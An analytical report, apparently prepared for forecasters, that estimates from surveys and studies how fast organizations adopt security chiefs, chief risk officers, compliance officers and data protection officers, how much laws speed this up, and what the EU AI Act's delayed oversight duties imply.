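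Two years later, the share with a CISO had risen to about 69% and the share meeting all four conditions to 17%. By then PwC had slightly loosened the second condition to include security chiefs who reported to the chief risk officer. The increase from 13% to 17% implies a 10-to-90 time of about 28 years, which is no more trustworthy than the other speeds from this survey. The gap between 69% and 17% is much too large for the sample to explain. Forecasters should expect companies to have a security function that reports to the top and checks its own work considerably later than the spread of the CISO title alone suggests.

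### Rules that require a security chief

New York's rule for financial firms took effect in March 2017 and gave the banks, insurers and other firms it covers until late August to designate a CISO. Firms that didn't have one could previously wait indefinitely, but now they had about six months, which is close to the time Citicorp took after the theft.

The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has a similar rule for financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. Since June 2023, its Safeguards Rule has required them to put a "Qualified Individual" in charge of their security program. The commission's 2019 proposal used the title CISO, but the final rule dropped it after companies objected that they would have to hire an expensive executive. As in New York, this person may work for a supplier. A mortgage broker can therefore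 comply without having a CISO, so counting CISO titles would leave out much of the rule's effect.

Having a lot of customer data or critical equipment to protect may affect use of the title as much as a legal requirement does. In the annual reports, financial companies are well ahead of manufacturers, at 51% to 28%, as expected if such rules had a large effect. But service companies reached 59%, and communications and energy companies 52%, although neither rule covers most of them.

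The comparison isn't a fair test of the rules, though. The financial category includes real estate trusts and shell companies with no business to protect, which lower its share. Many banks had also put someone in charge of security long before 2017 because the federal guidelines already required it. A proper test would follow the same firms from before 2017 and compare those under New York's rule with similar ones outside it. Without that test, a forecaster can conclude only that a rule can get firms to name someone within months. The later stages depend on what else the rule requires and whether anyone enforces it.

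### How long adoption takes

In the available data, under half of large American companies had a CISO in 2010 and 62% did in 2019, as did 78% of the very largest in 2024 and 71% of the top 200 in 2025. If the 2010 share was 45%, the rise to 71% in 2025 implies that adoption would take 60 years to go from 10% to 90%. That pace can't have held throughout, because it would put the 10% mark in 1983, twelve years before Katz became the first CISO. Large companies must have adopted the title faster before 2010 than after, so it is better to estimate the two ends of the curve separately.

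- **10% mark:** No survey covers it. It can hardly have come before about 1997, two years after Katz's appointment. It was probably no later than 2005, since nearly half of large companies had a CISO by 2010.
- **90% mark:** If the trend since 2010 continues, the top 200 will get there around 2043. The same calculation with the 78% for the very largest companies gives about 2033.

Those dates imply a 10-to-90 time of 28 to 46 years. The true time may be shorter, because some companies have a CISO but don't mention one in their annual report. If 90% of large companies had one by 2025, the time could be as short as 20 years. A reasonable range for large American companies is therefore 20 to 45 years, with a best estimate of about 30.

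The range for all listed companies is wider because it is based on one count and a guess about when the share with a security chief reached 10%. If that happened between 2000 and 2010, the 41% counted in 2024 implies a 10-to-90 time of 34 to 58 years. If the true share in 2024 was 60% because some companies didn't mention their security chiefs, the time would be 24 to 41 years. The overall range is therefore roughly 25 to 60 years. Even the upper end assumes that 90% of listed companies will eventually have a security chief, but many small ones may always leave the job to an IT manager or a supplier.

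## Chief risk officers in banks and other companies

Large financial institutions appointed chief risk officers (CROs) faster than large American companies appointed security chiefs. The share of these institutions with a CRO probably took about 20 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with about 30 years for security chiefs. Most of the rise came before US law required any bank to have a CRO. The post is much rarer outside finance, and the available counts there are too few to estimate how quickly it spread.

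### The first chief risk officers

James Lam became CRO of GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in 1993. According to The CFO's *Rise of the chief risk officer*, the company hired him to set up a new capital markets business. In Insurance Business' *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom*, Lam recalls choosing the title himself: "I put that title on my business card". GE Capital created the post while expanding, unlike Citicorp, which created its security post after a theft.

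Trade writers generally accept that Lam was the first to hold the title, but he wasn't the first to do the work. Pagach and Warr, who searched for several senior risk titles, found seven appointments in 1992, four of them at financial firms. Therefore, 1993 is a reasonable start date only for the title, as 1995 is for security chiefs.

According to the CFO's article, which appears to date from 2002 or earlier, 200 companies in the world had a board-level CRO. Surveys from the same period give a very different impression.

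### Deloitte's survey of financial institutions

The accounting firm Deloitte has surveyed banks, insurers and investment managers around the world every two years. Its *Global risk management survey, 12th edition* gives the share of surveyed firms with a chief risk officer or equivalent for years from 2002 onward. From 2006, it also gives the share with an enterprise risk management program, a company-wide system for managing all major risks together.

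| Year | CRO or equivalent | Enterprise risk management program |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 65% | – |
| 2004 | 81% | – |
| 2006 | 84% | 35% |
| 2008 | 73% | 36% |
| 2010 | 86% | 52% |
| 2012 | 89% | 62% |
| 2014 | 92% | 69% |
| 2016 | 92% | 73% |
| 2018 | 95% | 83% |
| 2020 | 100% | 84% |

The CRO figures rise more steadily than PwC's figures for security chiefs, but they have similar problems. The fall from 84% to 73% probably reflects a change in the sample, since otherwise about one in eight institutions with a CRO would have cut the post as the financial crisis was building. American Banker's *The Age of Enterprise Risk Management* puts the 2008 sample at 111 institutions, which gives a margin of error of about eight points even if Deloitte chose them at random.

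The 100% in 2020 also doesn't show that the post spread after 2018. The Canadian trade paper Investment Executive reported 162 participants in 2004, but only 57 took part in 2020, and nearly half of those had over $100 billion in assets. Even a random sample of 57 could show 100% if the true share were 95%.

Deloitte describes its survey respondents as CROs or their equivalents. It must use this description loosely, because it used the same one in 2010, when 14% of the institutions had neither. Still, institutions without a CRO or equivalent may be less likely to respond.

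A straight line fitted to the log-odds from 2002 to 2018 gives a 10-to-90 time of 35 years, but it also puts the 10% mark in 1978, fifteen years before Lam took the title of chief risk officer. The two ends of the curve therefore need separate estimates, as they did for security chiefs.

- **10% mark:** This was probably between 1994 and 1998. Any later, and the share would have had to go from 10% to 65% in under four years.
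- **90% mark:** Deloitte's figures cross 90% in about 2013. If institutions with a CRO were twice as likely to respond, the true share was only 48% in 2002 and reached 90% in about 2018.

These dates give a range of 15 to 24 years, and 20 is a fair central estimate for the large international institutions that dominate Deloitte's sample.

### The accounting scandals

The collapse of Enron in late 2001 and of WorldCom in 2002 led to new rules on how American companies are run. *Information Conveyed in Hiring Announcements of Senior Executives Overseeing Enterprise-Wide Risk Management* (Beasley, Pagach and Warr, 2007) lists several pressures on companies in those years, none of which required them to appoint a chief risk officer. The New York Stock Exchange told audit committees to discuss how their companies assess and manage risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required faster disclosure of material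 changes in a company's finances, and credit rating agencies began to look at risk management. Banks also faced new international capital rules that covered operational risks, such as fraud and system failures.

The timing offers little evidence that the scandals caused a wave of appointments. Pagach and Warr found 13 appointments in 2000 and 23 in 2001, the highest count for any year. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, so most of that year's appointments can't have been a response to its collapse. The count then fell to 14 in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004 and 3 in 2005.

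The share reported by Deloitte, on the other hand, rose from 65% to 81% between 2002 and 2004. Both sources could be right about different companies. Companies may also have stopped issuing press releases once the title was no longer news. Beasley and colleagues point out that some announcements may have concerned a replacement CRO or a new title for an existing risk manager.

The scandals did change how companies described the job. *The Determinants of Enterprise Risk Management* (Liebenberg and Hoyt, 2003) quotes announcements from 2000 and 2001 in which the new officer's task is to identify and assess the company's risks. Several later announcements put more weight on accountability and good corporate governance.

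### The financial crisis and the law that followed

The 2008 crisis had a clearer effect. American Banker's *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer*, an opinion article from shortly after the crisis, cites a survey in which 71% of publicly traded American banks and thrifts had a CRO, up from 40% three years earlier. That implies a 10-to-90 time of about ten years and a hazard rate of 22% a year. These estimates rest on only two readings, and the article doesn't give the sample sizes.

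About a third of the institutions that answered Deloitte's *Global risk management survey, seventh edition* in the third quarter of 2010 said they had established a CRO post in response to recent concerns about risk governance. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 survey, which found that 73% had a CRO. If 86% had one in 2010 and a third had created the post since the crisis, at most 53% of these institutions could have had one before. Some respondents probably counted strengthening an existing post as establishing one, and the sample had also changed.

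The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, first required large American banks to have a chief risk officer. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a publicly traded bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets had to designate an officer who had experience evaluating the bank's risks and reported directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Banks had until January 2015 to comply, about four and a half years, compared with about six months under New York's later rule on security chiefs.

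Few large institutions still needed to appoint a CRO when the law passed. In Deloitte's 2010 survey, 97% of institutions with at least $100 billion in assets already had one, as did 82% of those with under $10 billion. The log-odds of having a CRO in Deloitte's series rose by 0.15 a year in the eight years before the law and by 0.14 a year in the eight years after it. This is a weak test of the law's effect because most of the institutions are outside the United States, but it shows no sudden jump of the kind a legal deadline can cause.

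How many banks already complied depends on what counts as a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues, who found that the post had no significant effect on bank risk, counted only executives with "risk" in their title. They note that an earlier study also counted chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with company-wide responsibility. By that definition, every bank in the earlier study had a CRO by 2008, two years before the law. Even the narrower count shows only that a bank had appointed someone to the post, because the researchers couldn't tell from company filings whether the officer had the experience or the reporting lines that the law requires.

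### Smaller banks

Most American banks are far below the $50 billion threshold. *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?* (Stewart, 2026) reports a survey by the trade magazine *Bank Director* in which 54% of banks had a CRO. That included 61% of banks with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets and 96% of those with $5 billion to $10 billion.

Nearly all banks in the $5 billion to $10 billion group thus have a chief risk officer, though the 2010 law didn't require them to. Regulators may still have influenced the decision. A recruiter told Stewart that banks usually start to consider appointing one as they approach $1 billion, because supervisors look more closely above that size. A bank that expects to keep growing also has a reason to prepare for the next threshold. Some smaller banks can't afford the salary and divide the work among other staff.

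If the share of American banks with a CRO reached 10% between 1995 and 2005, the 54% share in 2026 implies that the rise from 10% to 90% would take roughly 40 to 60 years. This assumes that the smallest banks eventually create the post.

Stewart suggests that a bank start recruiting a chief risk officer 12 to 24 months before it wants the officer in place. Citicorp may have decided on a security chief and hired one in less time.

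### Companies outside finance

Pagach and Warr followed listed American companies of all kinds from 1990 to 2005, so their data allow a direct comparison between finance and other industries.

| Group | Company-years without a CRO appointment so far | Appointments | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms | 16,963 | 76 | 0.45% |
| All other companies | 67,399 | 61 | 0.09% |

Financial firms were about five times as likely as other companies to announce a first chief risk officer in a given year. The annual rates imply that about 7% of financial firms and 1.4% of other companies announced one over the 16 years.

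The 7% is far below the 84% that Deloitte found in 2006. The press search missed companies that made no announcement and covered thousands of small listed firms, whereas Deloitte surveyed mostly large institutions that chose to take part, so neither figure is a good estimate for the other group. The fivefold gap between industries is more reliable than the rates because the same search covered both industries. It would be misleading only if companies in one industry publicized their appointments more than those in the other.

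No series comparable to Deloitte's exists for non-financial companies. A 10-to-90 time calculated from a hazard rate of 0.09% would be thousands of years, which mostly reflects how few companies announce these appointments. It is better to leave the speed for non-financial companies blank in a forecast than to use the 20 years from finance.

### Which companies appoint one first

If companies create risk functions because they need them, those with more to lose should create them first. Three studies test this by comparing companies that appointed a chief risk officer (CRO) with companies that didn't.

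Liebenberg and Hoyt found 26 American companies that announced a chief risk officer between 1997 and 2001 and had the necessary financial data. Fifteen were in financial services, ten in energy, and one was an airline. They paired each with the company in the same narrow industry that was closest in total assets, then used a logistic regression to see how the two groups differed.

Of the explanations the study tested, only debt made a significant difference. Long-term debt averaged 38% of company value among companies that appointed a CRO and 30% among the others. The study estimated that each additional ten percentage points of debt multiplied the odds of an appointment by about 1.8. Its explanation is that lenders worry about a heavily indebted company taking bigger gambles with their money, and a CRO helps reassure them. Volatile earnings, growth prospects and large institutional shareholders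 made no measurable difference. But with only 52 companies, the study could detect only large effects, and the pairing deliberately removed most of the influence of size and industry.

Pagach and Warr's hazard model retained those two factors and covered more than five times as many appointments. The table expresses their main results as differences between two companies that are otherwise alike.

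| Difference | Effect on the yearly chance of appointing a CRO |
|---|---|
| Financial firm | 4.6 times as high |
| Utility | 4.3 times as high |
| Twice the market value | 32% higher |
| Liabilities larger by 10% of assets | 14% higher |
| Twice the volatility of cash flow | 10% higher |
| Institutions own 10 more percentage points of the shares | 8% higher |

Because companies vary so much in size, size can change the yearly chance of appointing a CRO by much more than the 32%. The median company that appointed a CRO had a market value of about $2.3 billion, compared with about $140 million for the median company that didn't. In the model, that difference alone roughly triples the chance.

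The effect of debt is less certain than that of volatile cash flow, because it disappears when the model includes only financial firms and in the smaller sample with data on executives' pay. The effect of volatile cash flow remains significant among financial firms, among banks, and among companies that are neither financial firms nor utilities. Banks with lower capital ratios were also more likely to appoint a CRO, by about 17% for each percentage point lower, although this result is based on 32 appointments.

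Companies whose market value had recently grown quickly were less likely to appoint a CRO. The effect vanished when Pagach and Warr used the change in share price instead, so it doesn't show that a falling share price prompts companies to act. They concluded that the effect reflected growth in the company's size, perhaps from acquisitions. It was also absent from the smaller sample.

In one study, companies whose chief executives held many stock options were more likely to have a chief risk officer (CRO). This was unexpected, because such executives gain when the share price swings widely. One possible reason is that boards had given the chief executive an incentive to take risks and appointed a CRO to limit those risks.

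Khan, Hussain and Mehmood (2016), in *Why do firms adopt enterprise risk management (ERM)?*, applied the same kind of model to French companies, using annual reports and 315 news announcements from 1999 to 2008. Companies were more likely to adopt ERM if they were closer to financial distress, had poor earnings or had independent boards. Regulatory pressure also contributed. French companies with better growth opportunities were more likely to adopt it too, but the opposite was true in the American study.

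Across the studies, companies with shakier finances tend to move earlier, so internal need has some influence, but its measured effects are small next to those of industry and size. The industry effect is itself hard to interpret. Pagach and Warr suggest that banks and utilities lead both because they are heavily regulated and because they already had well-established ways of managing risk. Liebenberg and Hoyt cite a 2002 survey of insurers in which fewer than half of American respondents named regulatory pressure and governance guidelines as a motive for company-wide risk management, compared with over 70% in Canada, where the rules were stricter.

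Investors' reactions are also inconclusive. Beasley and colleagues found no significant average change in share prices over the two days around each of 120 appointments from 1992 to 2003. Among non-financial companies, the reaction was better at those with volatile earnings but worse at those with more debt, even though debt was the only characteristic that distinguished the companies that appointed risk officers in Liebenberg and Hoyt's study.

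### The officer and the program

Deloitte's figures suggest that companies often appoint a CRO without starting an enterprise risk management program, although all three studies treat the appointment as a sign that a program is starting. In 2006, 84% of institutions had a CRO but only 35% had a program, so at least 49% had a CRO and no program. Programs didn't reach 84% until 2020, 14 years after CROs did if the 2006 figure is the better one, or 10 years if the 2010 figure is. The 10-to-90 time for programs is about 27 years.

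CROs' access to the board has spread more slowly still. The share of institutions whose boards meet the CRO in executive sessions, typically without other managers present, rose from 37% in 2008 to 51% in 2010 and 63% in 2020. The average pace over the whole period implies a 10-to-90 time of about 50 years. More than half of the increase came in the first two years after the crisis, and the rest came over the following ten.

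By 2020 the CRO reported to the chief executive at 70% of the institutions surveyed and to the board or one of its committees at 53%. At 21%, the chief executive was the most senior manager responsible for risk, even though every institution had a CRO or an equivalent.

### A test of stated intentions

In 2005 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, surveyed 137 risk managers from 17 industries about chief risk officers (CROs). Canadian Underwriter's *Chief risk officer position, a universal mainstay* (2005) reported that 45% said their company had a CRO or an equivalent, 24% expected to have one within two years, and 31% had no plans for one. The share with a CRO would have reached 69% in 2007 if all of those plans had worked out, but the survey can't show whether they did.

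The 69% can't be checked fairly because no later survey covers a similar group. Deloitte found that 73% of financial institutions had a CRO in 2008, but this doesn't confirm the 69%, because the share in Deloitte's survey was already 81% in 2004, before the Economist Intelligence Unit asked its question. Only 40% of listed American banks had a CRO shortly before the crisis, but they may have started from a much lower share than the risk managers' companies did, so that figure doesn't refute the 69% either.

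The plans would have required 44% of the companies without a CRO to appoint one within two years, a hazard rate of 25% a year. Deloitte's series implies 26% a year from 2002 to 2004, but only 8% a year from 2004 to 2006. American banks reached 22% during the financial crisis. So the risk managers were predicting that companies in 17 industries would match the fastest adoption recorded in finance, at a time when adoption in finance was slowing.

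The calculated speed depends heavily on how many companies followed through on their plans. If all of them had, the 10-to-90 time would be about 9 years, but if only half had, the share in 2007 would have been 57% and the 10-to-90 time about 18 years. Without a follow-up survey of the same companies, a forecaster should treat the share with firm plans as an upper limit on new adoption over the next two years.

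## Compliance officers, data protection officers and the effect of law

Nearly all large American banks had a chief risk officer before the law required one, so their history can't show how much a law speeds up appointments. Better evidence comes from US sentencing rules that reward companies for policing themselves, from the EU's requirement to appoint data protection officers, and from American cities, some of which had to adopt civil service rules while others could choose. The effect of the sentencing reward is too uncertain to measure. A binding requirement probably makes organizations appoint someone two to five times as fast, and three is a fair central estimate.

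### A discount on fines

In November 1991, guidelines took effect for sentencing companies in US federal courts. They reduce the fine for a company that already had an effective compliance program, a serious effort to prevent and detect crime by its own staff. Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, describe a 1986 hearing at which witnesses mentioned such programs only as something a court might order a convicted company to set up. The idea of rewarding companies for having one came up at hearings two or three years later, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). A November 1989 draft included the reward, so companies had two years' warning.

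The court starts with a base fine, which is the company's gain, the victims' loss or a figure from a table of offenses, whichever is largest. It then gives the company a culpability score, which starts at five points. The court adds points if, for example, senior managers took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation. It subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance program, and five if the company reported the crime before the authorities investigated, then cooperated and accepted responsibility. The score determines the lowest and highest multiples of the base fine that the guidelines recommend.

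Suppose a fraud by an employee costs customers $10 million, and this is the base fine. The company must also pay the customers back.

| What the company did | Score | Multiplier | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program, and no report to the authorities | 5 | 1 to 2 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program, but no report | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| No program, but reported the crime itself | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

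The program cuts the fine by 60%, and reporting the crime cuts it by at least 90%. A compliance department may therefore save the company more by finding a crime early enough to report it than by qualifying for the 60% cut.

Courts have rarely reduced an organization's fine for having a compliance program. Grilli and colleagues found that 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced from fiscal year 1992 to 2021 received this discount. About 90% of offenders had no compliance program, and of the 398 that had one, fewer than 3% qualified. One reason the discount was rare is that courts applied these rules on fines to only about half of the organizations, partly because the rules exclude environmental crimes and several other common offenses.

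The small number doesn't prove that the discount was pointless, because companies with good programs may commit fewer crimes, and since 1999 federal prosecutors have considered a company's program when deciding whether to charge it. But the discount was worth little to a typical offender. The median fine was $100,000, so a 60% cut would have saved $60,000, about what Citigroup paid one member of its compliance staff in 2015. Large companies had more to fear, because a few enormous fines raised the average to over $9 million.

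### Ethics officers and compliance officers

About 200 American companies had an ethics officer in 1992, and more than 500 did by February 1998. These figures come from a New York Times article, quoted by Grilli and colleagues, that called the guidelines one of the main reasons for the increase. The article doesn't give the number of companies that could have had an ethics officer, which is needed to calculate the share that did and how quickly it grew. If there were 1,000 such companies, the share would have risen from 20% to 50%, for a 10-to-90 time of 19 years. If there were 10,000, it would have risen from 2% to 5%, for a 10-to-90 time of 28 years.

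Chief risk officers took about 20 years to spread in finance, and security chiefs took about 30 years in large companies, mostly without an incentive comparable to the discount. Ethics officers may therefore have spread no faster than they would have without it.

Companies also faced pressures other than the discount. Defense contractors had adopted compliance programs early, after procurement scandals in the 1980s, which may be why 200 companies had an ethics officer so soon after the guidelines took effect. In 1996 a Delaware court held that directors have a duty to see that their company has adequate information and reporting systems, and many lawyers took this to mean that shareholders could sue directors personally over a missing compliance program. The Practice also cites stock exchange listing rules and the corporate scandals of the 2000s as reasons for the growth in later years.

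The United States had 291,000 compliance officers in 2021, up from 198,000 in 2011. These figures count people, so they don't measure the share of employers that have compliance officers. A company that goes from one compliance officer to ten raises the total by nine without changing that share. Citigroup alone reported 26,000 compliance staff in 2015. The official definition also includes government inspectors who check licenses and permits.

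The guidelines had a clearer effect on what a compliance program contains. Amendments in 2004 required training for senior staff and spelled out the board's duty to oversee the program. Since 2010 a company can sometimes get the discount even if senior managers took part in the crime, but only if the people who run its compliance program report directly to the board. The discount therefore rewards the fourth stage of building a risk function, authority to escalate, as well as the first. Several regulators, including those for energy and the environment, later used the criteria to set their own penalties.

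### A deadline for data protection officers

The EU adopted its main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and gave organizations until May 25, 2018 to comply. The law requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises on the rules and checks that the organization follows them. According to Data Gers, a French local government website, the duty covers all public services, but it covers companies and associations only under certain conditions, such as when a company's main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The DPO can be an employee or an outside supplier, and several organizations can share one.

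France has the most useful figures because it had a voluntary version of the post, the data protection correspondent, from 2005. The French regulator CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2017* (2018) gives the number of organizations that had a correspondent in the year before the deadline. The law firm Hunton (2018) reported CNIL's count from about four months after the deadline, and Fennessy's *GDPR at One Year* (2019) gives the next two counts. The last two are from CNIL's *Activity report 2019* (2020) and CNIL (2026).

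| Date | French organizations with an officer | People doing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (voluntary post) | 18,802 | 5,107 |
| About September 2018 | 24,500 | 13,000 |
| End of 2018 | 39,500 | – |
| Mid-April 2019 | 51,866 | 17,905 |
| 2019 | 64,900 | 21,000 |
| 2025 | 109,249 | – |

Most organizations acted after the deadline, despite two years' notice. Four months after the deadline, the number was only 22% of its 2025 level, and it took about a year to reach 50%.

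Before the law applied, an average of about 1,600 French organizations a year appointed a correspondent. The total grew by about 23,000 a year in 2018 and 2019, and by about 7,400 a year from 2020 to 2025. Growth was about 15 times as fast as before the law in the first two years and 5 times as fast after that. These ratios overstate the law's effect on any one organization, because the total would probably have grown faster over time anyway, as it does early in an S-curve.

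Figures from other countries show that registrations can overstate how many DPO posts were new. In Austria, 35 organizations registered a DPO in 2017 and 4,754 did in 2018, a 136-fold increase. But the law also made organizations report their DPO's contact details to the regulator, so some of them may have had someone doing the job before. The problem is worse in Germany, which accounted for about half of the 376,305 registrations that Fennessy's organization documented in 12 countries. German law had required DPOs long before 2018, so many of the German registrations recorded existing posts.

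In the United Kingdom, 32,863 organizations had registered a DPO by May 2019, while more than 600,000 had registered as handling personal data. The ratio, about 5%, doesn't measure compliance, because most small businesses that handle personal data don't need a DPO.

### Seven years after the deadline

Every French commune (municipality) must have a data protection officer (DPO). *RGPD & Mutualisation* (2025), a study by Déclic, an association of public IT providers that serve local governments, found that 52.1% of communes had one in October 2025, over seven years after the deadline. The share varied greatly with the size of the commune.

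| Residents | Communes with a DPO, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 47% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 60% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 79% |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 89% |
| Over 50,000 | about 90% |

Between June and October 2025 the overall share rose by 1.1 percentage points. That pace implies a 10-to-90 time of about 33 years, close to the estimate for security chiefs in large American companies, most of which had no legal duty to appoint one. Nearly all of the increase came from communes that use a DPO from a shared public IT provider. The number of these communes rose by 363, while the total rose by about 380. For a village with a part-time clerk, having a DPO to share may matter more than the legal duty to appoint one.

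Enforcement was slow. CNIL first warned communes without a DPO in June 2021, three years after the deadline, according to the law firm Seban & Associés (2023). In April 2022 it ordered 22 communes to appoint one within four months (CNIL, 2023). Kourou, a town in French Guiana, didn't respond. CNIL fined it €5,000 in February 2023, almost five years after the deadline, and gave it three more months. In December CNIL fined the town another €5,000, with a further €150 for each day of delay after two months (CNIL, 2023).

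A commune that ignored the law was also unlikely to be inspected. CNIL carried out 323 inspections of all kinds in 2025. Even if it had inspected only communes, it would have reached less than 1% of them.

Many organizations that appointed a DPO gave the person few means to do the job. CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) reports that, of 2,390 French DPOs surveyed in November 2025, 77% worked without a team and 66% had no budget. Among those employed by the organizations they served, 60% spent a quarter of their time or less on data protection. The law covers most of the stages of building, since it says that a DPO must have the necessary resources, must report to the highest level of management and can't be dismissed for doing the job. But many organizations completed the first stage and stopped before the third.

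### Civil service rules in American cities

The French figures don't show what would have happened without the law. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, come closer to answering that question by studying a much older reform. They tracked the adoption of civil service rules in 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. Under these rules, cities hired staff on merit, usually by examination, whereas politicians had previously been able to give city jobs to their supporters.

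Some states required their cities to adopt the rules, and others let cities choose. Of the 74 cities under a state requirement, over a third adopted the rules in the first year, over 60% within ten years, and all within 37 years. The 93 cities without a requirement took about 50 years to reach 60%, at least five times as long.

The requirement had its largest effect in the first year. Where adoption was voluntary, an average of about 1.8% of the cities that had not yet adopted the rules did so each year. Where it was required, at least 33% adopted them in the first year. If exactly a third adopted then and 60% had done so by the tenth year, the average rate after the first year was about 5.5% of the remaining cities a year, three times the voluntary rate. Most cities that ignored the requirement in its first year therefore went on ignoring it for some time, much like the French communes.

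States weren't assigned the requirement at random. Tolbert and Zucker note that states legislated where opposition was weak. Cities in those states might have adopted the rules sooner anyway, in which case local politics explains some of the fivefold difference. If those cities would have reached 60% adoption in 25 years without the requirement, then the requirement made them only two and a half times as fast.

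### A multiplier for a binding law

The communes provide a second estimate, but it requires an assumed speed of voluntary adoption. A reasonable choice is the 30-year 10-to-90 time for security chiefs in large American companies. The share of communes that already had a data protection correspondent at the deadline is also unknown, and the table assumes 10%.

| Case | Time with the law | Time without it | Times as fast |
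|---|---|---|---|
| American cities, to reach 60% | 10 years or less | About 50 years | At least 5 |
| The same, if their states' politics had already halved the time | 10 years or less | 25 years (assumed) | At least 2.5 |
| French communes with over 50,000 residents, from 10% to 90% | 7.4 years | 30 years (assumed) | About 4 |
| All French communes, from 10% to 52% | 7.4 years | 16 years (assumed) | About 2 |

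If a quarter of communes had a correspondent by 2018, the multipliers fall to about 3 for the larger towns and about 1 for communes as a whole. Even without a law, the larger towns might also have moved faster than American companies, since they hold data on more people and can more easily afford the staff.

A multiplier of 3 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for organizations with the staff to comply, with a range of 2 to 5. For very small organizations that expect no inspection, 1 to 2 is more realistic. Starting in the year the law takes effect, a forecaster can multiply the hazard rate by this figure. If 5% of the organizations without a function would create one voluntarily each year, a multiplier of 3 raises this to about 15%. Half of them would then have the function in a little over four years, compared with 13 to 14 years without the law.

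This simple version spreads the effect evenly over time, but the American cities and the French organizations both moved fastest soon after the requirement took effect. It is therefore better suited to forecasts over five to ten years than to forecasts of the first year.

The multiplier also applies only to organizations that the law covers and that don't yet have the function. When a law arrives late, as it did for chief risk officers in large banks, few such organizations remain. Finally, the multiplier applies only to naming a person. The French survey provides no evidence that a budget or a team arrives three times as fast.

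### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't require companies to appoint an AI officer, but several of its duties for "high-risk" systems are hard to meet unless somebody has that job. The main ones are in Articles 17, 26 and 27. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

| Duty | Who must do it | Stage of building it implies |
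|---|---|---|
| Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Organizations that use the system | A person is named |
| Suspend the system, and tell the supplier and the regulator, if it appears to pose a serious risk | Organizations that use the system | Authority to stop |
| Assess the effect on people's rights before first use | Public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers | A mandate, at least for this task |
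| Keep a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what | Companies that supply the system | A person is named and a mandate is written |

The duty to suspend goes further than New York's rule for security chiefs, which gives them no power to stop anything. However, the law lets each organization decide who can order a suspension. A bank could have a credit manager oversee its loan software and someone in human resources oversee its hiring software, with no central AI risk function. Counting chief AI officers would therefore miss much of the law's effect, just as counting security chiefs misses the "Qualified Individuals" at American mortgage brokers.

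Many organizations may give AI oversight to the DPO they already have. In CNIL's survey, 39% of DPOs at organizations with an AI strategy, or with one in preparation, named the DPO's office among those responsible for overseeing AI projects. The head of IT came first, at 44%. Among DPOs whose organizations use AI or plan to, 71% favored extending their role to the AI Act. But only 27% said they knew the Act well, and 49% named lack of time or resources as an obstacle in AI projects. An organization that gave the work to its DPO could name someone at once, but in many cases that person would have no team and only a few hours a week for the job.

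### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU has since delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, dates the change to July 27, six days before the first original deadline.

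CNIL's survey of French organizations ran from November 5 to 21, 2025, about nine months before the original deadline. The European Commission proposed the delay on November 19, two days before the survey closed. According to their DPOs, 31% of organizations that used AI or planned to were prepared for the law or preparing, and 55% had not started. Another 10% said the law's rules on risky AI didn't apply to them, and the rest didn't know.

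| Organizations using or planning to use AI | Prepared or preparing | Not started |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 employees | 20% | 56% |
| 50 to 999 employees | 32% | 55% |
| 1,000 employees or more | 40% | 52% |
| Private sector | 35% | 50% |
| Public sector | 25% | 64% |

Even the 31% figure overstates how many organizations were prepared, because only 6% were very well prepared and the other 25% were still working on it. 19% had a formal AI strategy or policy, and another 46% were writing one. The survey covered only organizations with a data protection officer, which are probably more attentive to regulation than most.

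These answers are a baseline from before the delay, and measuring the delay's effect on preparation would require asking similar organizations the same question again. Until then, the multiplier gives a rough estimate. If 100 companies that use high-risk AI had nobody in charge of its risks in August 2026, and 5% of such companies would name someone each year without a law, about 7 would have done so by December 2027. Under a law that tripled the rate from August 2026, about 20 would have. The delay would then leave 13 more of the 100 with nobody in charge at the new deadline. The difference would be about 6 with a multiplier of 2 and about 25 with a multiplier of 5.

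The real effect could be smaller if companies use the extra time to prepare for December 2027. The French experience with DPOs gives little reason to expect this, since most organizations there had two years' notice and still acted after the deadline. The effect could also be larger, because companies that waited in 2026 saved money and may expect the EU to move the date again.

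## How much incidents and insurers speed things up

A serious incident can lead to a new industry body within weeks or months, but individual companies usually respond much less. Over the few years after a ransomware attack, the companies hit broadened their security roughly twice as fast as similar companies that weren't hit. A breach at another company in the same industry has only a small measured effect. Insurers have had the most influence where they inspect and can refuse cover, but there is too little evidence to say how much they speed up the creation of risk functions.

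### A worm and a reactor accident

On November 2, 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the internet. An informal network of users and administrators brought it under control. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then set up a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University (DARPA, 1988). One copy of the announcement is dated December 13, 41 days after the worm.

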